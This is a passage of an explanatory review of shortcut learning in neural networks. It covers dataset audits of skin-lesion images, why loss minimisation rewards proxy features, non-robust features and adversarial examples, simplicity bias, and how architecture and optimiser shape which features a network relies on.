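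Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label. It is based on mutual information, MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The researchers adjust the result for chance, so that 0 means the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 means it determines the label. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, and an attribute has two equally common values. If 63% of lesions with one value are malignant and 37% of those with the other are, the attribute's utility is about 0.05.

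Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, apply it to images it hasn't seen, and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. For skin images, they do this separately for benign and malignant lesions.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, shows why the separation matters. The researchers invented an artefact that appeared in no image and assigned its label more often to malignant lesions. Networks trained to detect it did much better than chance, because they could recognise malignant lesions and guess that those had the artefact. Once the researchers took the diagnosis into account, detectability fell to about zero.

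Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They used malignant or benign as the label and left out images with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
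| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size score highest on both measures. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks could not get the original height directly. The networks probably recovered it from traces of the camera or clinic, for which height and year can be proxies. A designer who worried only about patients' characteristics would not have thought to check year or image size.

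Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. To estimate the worst case, the researchers added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images, with about the same utility as the real attributes. When they reversed the mark's link with malignancy in the test images, the trained network's AUC fell by about 0.2. However, high scores don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age, for example, has some utility here but is also a real risk factor for melanoma.

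Skin colour has a detectability of 0.424, so a network can partly recover it from the images. Its utility is 0.000, which means that in this dataset skin colour alone doesn't help predict whether a lesion is malignant, so a network would gain nothing in training from using it by itself.

G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time, so it could miss what a network gains by combining skin colour with something else. Suppose malignant lesions were mostly on fair skin at one clinic and mostly on dark skin at another. Skin colour could have zero utility overall, yet it would be very useful to a network that could also recognise the clinic.

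A network could do worse on dark skin because it had seen few examples, even if skin colour had zero utility as a clue to the diagnosis. Another attribute can also stand in for a patient characteristic. In hospital records that Drenkow and colleagues audited, all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on the medical specialty could therefore treat groups differently even if it never used sex or race directly.

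The result for skin colour also applies only to this dataset. In HAM10000, another collection of skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin colour as the second most worrying attribute, after image source and ahead of rulers and surgical ink. G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes, so they could include rulers and ink only because someone had noted which images contained them.

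## Why minimising training error rewards any feature that predicts

When a feature helps predict the label, using it lowers the loss, so training rewards the model for using it, whether or not the designers wanted that. Some features don't help. In ISIC 2019, for example, skin colour alone did not help predict the label.

### What the loss measures

Designers usually train classifiers by empirical risk minimisation. Risk is the average loss over all the inputs a model could meet. Nobody can calculate that, so training minimises the average over the training examples instead, which is the empirical risk. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy:

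average loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to that label. An example adds 0.105 to the sum if the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if the probability is 0.1. Both amounts are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The formula contains inputs, labels and probabilities, but nothing that marks one part of an input as the part to use.

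A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real proportions. If 95% of pictures with certain features show melanomas, the best output for such a picture is 0.95. To get all these proportions right, a model has to use every feature that adds information about the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes machines trained this way as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

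### A core feature and a better proxy

Suppose half the moles in a dataset are melanomas. An irregular border, the core feature, appears in 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, so it matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. Ink, the proxy, matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. Border and ink are independent among moles with the same diagnosis.

| What the model can use | Lowest possible loss (nats) | Accuracy | Accuracy if the ink's link reverses |
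| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Border | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Ink | 0.199 | 95% | 5% |
| Border and ink | 0.119 | 95% | 5% |

The best model that uses only the border always gives a probability of 0.9 to the diagnosis the border suggests. Its average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325. For the best model that uses only the ink, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the average loss is 0.199.

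The model can reduce its loss further by using both features. Border and ink indicate the same diagnosis for 86% of moles, and the model can give that diagnosis a probability of 0.994. For the other 14%, the ink gives odds of 19 to 1 for one diagnosis and the border gives 9 to 1 for the other. The combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the diagnosis indicated by the ink, a probability of 0.68. The average loss is 0.86 × 0.036 + 0.14 × 0.628, or 0.119.

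The best model therefore follows the ink whenever the ink and the border disagree. The border affects only the model's confidence, so its accuracy is the same as with ink alone. If ink matches the diagnosis only 5% of the time at another clinic, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. A model that used only the border would still get 90% right.

The proxy can lower the loss even when it is the weaker predictor. If ink matched the diagnosis only 80% of the time, the best model would follow the border whenever the two disagreed, but it would still use the ink to adjust its confidence. Its loss would be 0.252, compared with 0.325 for a model that used the border alone.

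Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on a task much like this one. They gave pictures of handwritten digits one label for 0–4 and another for 5–9. They then swapped the label on a random 25% of the pictures, so a network using only the digit's shape would get at most 75% right on average. Finally, they coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another.

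The network got 87.4% of the training pictures right. On test pictures where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, it got 17.1% right, while a network given the pictures in grey got 73.0%. Going by colour every time would have scored about 10%, so colour decided most of the first network's answers but not quite all. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two binary signals. There too, the model with the lower training loss uses the stronger signal and does far worse when that signal's link with the label reverses.

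Relying on ink is statistically correct for the training distribution, so it isn't a bug in the optimiser. A better optimiser would get closer to the same rule, because ignoring the ink leaves the loss higher than necessary. The mistake is to expect ink to stay predictive wherever people use the model, and nobody can tell from the training data whether it will.

Ink may even add information, because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, a doctor who marks a mole as suspicious may know something that the image doesn't show. The best predictor for the training data then has to use the ink. But if people use the model to help make the diagnosis, it will see moles that no doctor has marked yet.

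A mark like this is a consequence of the doctor's judgement, and an outcome's consequence can predict it better than its cause does. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, an outcome equals its cause plus random noise (with variance 10, say), and a consequence equals the outcome plus noise with variance 1. Minimising squared error gives the cause a weight of 1/11 and the consequence a weight of 10/11.

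These calculations don't account for every case, because networks can rely on a proxy more than is optimal, or use one even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

### When several rules do equally well

In the ink example, the loss favours one rule, so every well-trained copy of the model should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where the loss doesn't favour a single rule and arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, determine which one the model learns. For example, if the border and the ink both matched the diagnosis every time, a model could reach zero loss using either.

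A standard epidemic model illustrates underspecification. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, which is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once with the first pair of values, compared with under 5% with the second. Fitting the early counts more precisely would not help a forecaster choose between the two pairs.

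Genetic risk scores have a similar problem, because some genetic variants occur together so often that a score can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure that differed in which of these variants they used. The scores did about equally well on British people left out of the training data, but their performance varied much more on non-British people. A score's performance on the British group was only weakly correlated with its performance on the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135).

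The researchers also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but accuracy still varied several times as much between its copies on these as on ordinary ones.

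Designers could train several copies of a network and keep the one that does best on an extra test, but that copy may not keep its advantage on other test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scores networks by how often a proof guarantees that tiny changes to an input can't alter the answer. Networks that scored well on one test set of handwritten digits also scored well on another, but for a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between scores on the two test sets was as low as 31.1%.

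### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks use predictive patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these alterations change features that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as aberrations.

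"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. If f(x) is the value of a feature for input x, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when each input is given the small change that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

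Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took a training photograph, of a dog for example, and picked a new class, such as cat. They changed the pixels slightly until the network classified the picture as a cat, although people would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", and did the same with the rest of the training photographs.
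4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they picked each new class at random. In another, they used a fixed rule that gave every class its own replacement, so that all dogs became cats, for example. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

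| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from what people can see would get almost nothing right, because it would call ordinary dogs cats and mislabel every other class in the same way. The new network got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned from the pixel changes. Those changes could help only if similar patterns also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. The original network relied on the patterns too, since changing them changed its answer.

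Designers could not have named these patterns in advance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may not see sharply enough to recognise them, or may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

### Objections and later evidence

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal Distill, Goh (2019) objected that the pixel changes might contain faint traces of robust features. To test this, Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-class pictures, it got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, so such traces probably explain part of the random-class result. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it got 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is better evidence for non-robust features.

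Eric Wallace suggested in another reply that the second network might just be copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be reproducing the first one's parameters. It may well be learning the first network's features, but these would not help it classify ordinary photographs unless they predicted the label.

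In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Nakkiran looked for pixel changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Only 0.8% of these changes also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of changes made by the standard method. A network trained on the altered pictures, labelled with new classes picked by a fixed rule, classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

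Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the standard method and got weaker results than the original. With one limit on the size of the pixel changes, the new network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the answer it had learned from the visible content for 40.4%. With another kind of limit, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Whether the hidden patterns outweigh the visible ones therefore seems to depend on how researchers alter the pixels.

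Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed rule. To measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are, they trained four more copies of a network and checked whether examples that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 3 on a 255-point scale, about 40% of the successful examples had little effect on the copies, so they probably exploited quirks of one network. With a limit of 8, only 0.2% had little effect on the copies.

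Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns deserve to be called features. They trained networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, using four methods. One method used labels, and the other three, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, did not. They then tested how accurately images could be classified from each network's activations. With the worst method, training on non-robust pictures gave 31% of the accuracy that training on ordinary pictures gave. Training on pictures with only robust features gave at least 79% of that accuracy with every method.

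Non-robust features may be of little use for learning about images in general. But Li and colleagues extracted them from networks trained to predict labels, and these features do help with that task, which is the only one the classification loss measures.

Medical images seem to contain such patterns too. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-class experiment on five sets of small medical images. The new networks scored 81.62% at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%) and 59.24% at classifying tissue slides (guessing would give 11%). Some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh found.

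Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on features that tiny changes to the input can flip. The table shows the average accuracy across classes for two of the five sets. The degraded images had artificial faults such as blur, noise or altered contrast.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.55% | 76.08% |
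| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% |

As with the ink, features that raise accuracy on ordinary test images can lower it when conditions change. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on the degraded images.

Non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the standard network was right, and on another 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the standard network's accuracy on the first group fell from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the second group from zero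 to 31.8%.

Some of this disagreement would arise between any two networks. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, which differed only in their random seeds, gave different answers on 16% of photographs from the same collection. But training minimises the average error over all the examples, and the fine detail seems to help on average, since the standard network was 5.7 percentage points more accurate overall.

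## Why training prefers some predictive features to others

Networks sometimes rely on a proxy more heavily than the best possible predictor would, or even rely on one that predicts less well than the core feature. The loss alone doesn't explain this. It happens partly because some features are easier to extract from the input than others.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data:

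1. Pick a label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Each comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ if the label is +1 and on −μ if it is −1. The sign of each number is then the best guess at the label from that number alone. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04.
3. Multiply each number by a constant, its amplification, and spread the result over 100 input values by multiplying it by a fixed random list of 100 numbers.
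4. In some experiments, pass a feature's list through several random network layers, which scramble the feature without destroying it. The number of layers is the feature's nesting.
5. Add the two lists together to get the input.

Amplifying a feature makes it larger but no more informative. Multiplying z_s by 64 does not change its sign, and a classifier can cancel the scaling with a weight 64 times smaller.

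Both features help to predict the label, so even an ideal classifier may rely on the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract that amount:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They measure reliance on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If a_s is the share of grid points where the classifier's answer matches the sign of z_s, and a_c is the share where it matches the sign of z_c, their formula amounts to:

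reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

A classifier that follows only the shortcut matches z_s everywhere and z_c half the time, so it scores 1, while one that follows only the core feature scores −1. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s and scores about −0.67. A network that scored −0.2 would have a shortcut bias of 0.47, even though it still used the core feature more than the shortcut.

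When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. They were still biased toward a shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.85 when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. With enough amplification, networks can prefer the less predictive feature outright.

Training may favor larger features because their size affects the output twice. A gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the changed weight then multiplies that same input. A feature 64 times as large can therefore initially move the output 4,096 (64²) times as far in one step. This advantage need not last in a linear model, which has a single best solution and can eventually reach it, and linear models did turn out to be relatively unbiased.

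A single hidden layer was enough to create a shortcut bias if it used a nonlinear activation function, the fixed operation that a network applies after each weighted sum. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks with ReLU or tanh, another nonlinear function, had a larger shortcut bias than linear networks trained on the same data. Adding layers increased the bias further, as did nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut.

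Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer mathematically. A linear network was equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A ReLU network was more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. So it becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. This result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof uses an approximation of the ReLU network and assumes that the features vary little within each class.

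In pictures, a feature can be amplified by covering more pixels. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square in random places, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. When both shapes were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive.

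Photographs gave similar results. A network trained to classify birds relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would, and one trained to classify celebrity portraits as attractive or not likewise relied too much on smiling. The researchers inferred that these features were more available because the networks relied on them too much, so these results alone can't confirm that availability caused the excess reliance. The networks classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, which is better evidence for that cause.

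### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be more available because the rule that uses it is simpler. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers had often cited it as a reason networks work well on new data, since a simple rule is less likely to fit the training set by chance. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

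"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. Its example is telling white swans from bears. Colour needs only a simple boundary but fails on polar bears. Shape almost always works, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

Researchers trained neural networks on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. One feature was linear, with positive examples on one side of a threshold and negative examples on the other. The rest were "slabs", in which the two classes occupied five alternating bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds to separate them. After training, the networks did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the linear feature's values across examples. Shuffling all the slabs didn't change the predictions,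 even in a dataset with 249 slabs and one linear feature.

When the researchers left out the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. The researchers also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. On data with one linear feature and one three-band slab, training builds up the weights on the linear feature and barely changes those on the slab.

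Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of several seven-band slabs could give 100%. Networks relied only on the linear feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They fit 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they seem to have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a slab. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help.

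The researchers repeated the test with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when trained on vehicles alone. These datasets are deliberately stark, and the paper only hypothesizes that proxies in real data tend to be simple features.

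### When more data changes the preferred rule

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how much predictivity a network will give up for simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a rate for this trade-off, based on an older idea called minimum description length.

Suppose someone has to send a list of labels to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a rule and then send whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. A simple rule is cheap to describe but leaves more to correct. Leaving out the part of the cost that is the same for every rule, the total is:

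total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

N is the number of training examples. The excess is how many more bits it takes, on average, to encode a label than it would with the best possible predictor. The proposal is that networks behave roughly as if they chose the rule with the lowest total, although nothing in training calculates this total.

Suppose a proxy rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.10 bits per example, while a robust rule takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05. For N examples, the totals are equal when 100 + 0.10N = 1,100 + 0.05N, which gives N = 20,000. The proxy rule has the smaller total until N passes that point, after which the robust rule does.

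The robust rule may not always give the shortest total description. Suppose clinics use ink differently, and a third rule identifies the clinic from traces in the image, then interprets the ink according to that clinic's practice. If this rule takes 6,100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.01, its total is shorter than the robust rule's beyond 125,000 examples.

| Training examples | Proxy rule (bits) | Robust rule (bits) | Clinic-specific rule (bits) |
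| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 600 | 1,350 | 6,150 |
| 20,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| 50,000 | 5,100 | 3,600 | 6,600 |
| 125,000 | 12,600 | 7,350 | 7,350 |
| 500,000 | 50,100 | 26,100 | 11,100 |

The clinic-specific rule is the best predictor for these clinics but may fail at a new one. On this account, more data of the same kind first helps and later hurts, because training selects the robust rule only between 20,000 and 125,000 examples. The selected rule changes only because the penalty for using a more complicated rule is spread over more examples, while the correlations in the data stay the same.

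Marty and colleagues tested both switches on a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured-digit task. In the first test, shape always matched the label and colour matched it 75% of the time. Networks trained on few pictures relied mostly on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

For the second test, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a shape-only rule to 85% accuracy. They also divided the pictures equally into two environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone could not predict the label. The last column of pixels held one of 50 watermark patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out which colour code applied and get every label right. As the training set grew, reliance on shape rose, then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks.

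Changing the data moved the switching points in the predicted directions. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more to memorise. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That figure is impressive, but the prediction relies on measurements from trained networks as well as the data. To estimate a rule's model bits, the researchers trained networks on data in which only the relevant feature predicted the label, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the networks had learned the rule. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The account uses how fast networks learn each feature separately to predict what happens when features compete, but it doesn't explain why they learn some features faster than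 others. The tests also used small networks and features that were easy to separate, and even then the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This account may help explain Shah and colleagues' 95% result. Their networks had enough examples to learn the slabs when no simpler feature was present, but perhaps not enough to make a slab worth its extra complexity when a nearly perfect linear feature was available.

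### Architecture, initialisation or optimiser

Researchers disagree about what makes some rules easier to learn. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes the difference to how a network's parameters determine its function. If far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, almost any search through the settings will tend to find a simple one. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that untrained networks with random parameters compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in the input.

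If this view is right, gradient descent shouldn't be essential for finding networks that work on new data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which several methods that don't use gradients, including drawing parameters at random, also found such networks.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which parts of a network's architecture favour simple functions. They gave networks random parameters and measured how complicated the resulting functions were. Networks with ReLU activations almost always computed simple functions, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With tanh or sine activations, adding layers or increasing the weights made the functions much more complicated. Residual connections, which let values skip past a layer, made the functions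 simpler.

They then trained networks on pictures of a digit beside a coloured band, where both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted the label. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, they could adjust the preferred complexity by multiplying each function's input by a constant. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. The networks did best on the digit with a medium constant, and worse with a larger one. So a preference for complexity doesn't always prevent shortcuts, because the preferred level of complexity has to suit the core feature.

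The evidence on initialisation is harder to interpret. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. This could mean the starting parameters determine which feature a network uses. But when Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started training from parameters that computed a complex function, the trained network computed a simpler one. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained and the trained network.

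*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the architecture fixed and changes the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. It compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training loop that uses a small batch of examples at each step, with Adam, which also adjusts the step size separately for every parameter. In one test, a coloured patch in the corner matched the digit's class during training, and the researchers reversed the colours afterwards. The other tests used Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle pictures, with the digit now matching the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always matching it. For these, the researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of pictures a network handles worst, usually one where the proxy misleads.

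| Test | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with the patch colours reversed | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit blacked out, worst group | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

Adam reduced the reliance on the proxy but was far from ending it, since guessing would get 50% in the worst group. The last row shows that even the SGD networks encoded a good deal about the vehicle, but their final layer made little use of it. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on four widely used benchmarks, two of images and two of text.

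However, the advantage of a less simplicity-biased optimiser depends on the data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied a newer optimiser, Muon, which rescales each update so that it is equally strong along all the main directions in which it changes a layer's weights. They added a pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the answer. Networks trained on these pictures with SGD relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

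Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking of SGD and Muon. SGD favors the stronger feature, which was the digit when the pixel was faint and the proxy pixel when it was bright. After training with a bright pixel, Muon, which learns both features together, did better than SGD on pictures without the pixel. Brightness here works like Hermann and colleagues' amplification.

Batch size may matter too. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias on coloured digits, while adding random noise to the pictures increased it. They also derive that training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the core feature. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the two features.

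This evidence doesn't support a single cause. Changing the activation function alters which feature a network relies on, and so does changing only the optimiser. The experiments without gradients show that networks can find rules that work on new data from the same source even when they aren't trained with SGD, but tests on such data don't show whether a network used a proxy. Most likely, the architecture makes some rules much easier to reach than others, and the optimiser affects which of the reachable rules the network learns.

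### Which architectures rely on shortcuts most

Shah and colleagues found the same extreme preference for simpler features in every type of network they tried. But the features in their datasets differed so much in simplicity that any differences between architectures might not have shown up.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares three types of neural network on four collections of small images with artificial shortcuts. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate, relied on the shortcuts most. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, relied on them least, and plain fully connected networks fell in between. The networks relied on the shortcuts more when trained at higher learning rates, which make each training step larger.

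*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, a shorter version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), adds that transformers almost entirely ignored the real content of the images when they had no positional encodings, which mark where each patch belongs in the image. This fits the idea of availability, because without positions the shape of an object spread over many patches is hard to recover, while the brightness of a single patch is as easy to use as before.

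The ranking of architectures may not hold for other shortcuts. The artificial shortcuts differed between classes in position and intensity, and convolutional networks are poorly suited to using position, as in the star-and-moon example. Small filters detect fine texture easily, so a shortcut based on it could change the ranking.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether a measure called cue precision predicts shortcut reliance within each of several model families, without ranking the families overall. It covers convolutional networks, transformers, and models pretrained without labels or on images paired with text. Its main tests use images in which the object indicates one class and an overlaid texture indicates another.

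## How reliance on a proxy forms during training

An example has less effect on each training step once the network classifies it confidently and correctly. If a proxy lets the network do this for most examples early on, later steps depend heavily on the few examples where the proxy fails.

### How much each example counts

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the network puts out one number, f(x), whose sign is its answer. The margin is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the network is more confident. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

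loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

The slope of this curve at a margin of m is −1/(1 + e^m), so an example with that margin has a weight of 1/(1 + e^m) in the next training step. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at +4 and 0.982 at −4.

Now suppose the proxy agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples (the majority group) and disagrees in the other 5% (the minority group), while the core feature always agrees. Both features take the value +1 or −1. Relying more on the proxy raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's, so the pull towards the proxy is the majority's combined weight minus the minority's. Relying more on the core feature raises every margin, so the pull towards it is the sum of the two groups' weights. The table follows a network that has so far learned only the proxy.

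| | Margins of 0 (start) | Margins of ±2.94 | Margins of ±4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of one majority example | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Weight of one minority example | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.982 |
| Majority's combined weight | 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.017 |
| Minority's combined weight | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.049 |
| Pull towards the proxy | 0.45 | 0 | −0.032 |
| Pull towards the core feature | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.066 |

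At the start of training, the core feature has slightly more influence on the model, so the model comes to rely more on the proxy only if the proxy is easier to use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the proxy's strength, multiplied by the difference between the majority's and minority's shares of the data, must exceed the core feature's strength. With a 95% majority, the proxy has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. When this condition holds, the majority's expected loss early in training is below ln 2 (the loss at a margin of 0), and the minority's is above it.

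At margins of ±4, the 5% minority has almost three times the majority's combined weight in the gradient. The two groups balance at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. A network that could use only the proxy would stop there, assigning 95% probability to the label the proxy indicates.

### Gradient starvation

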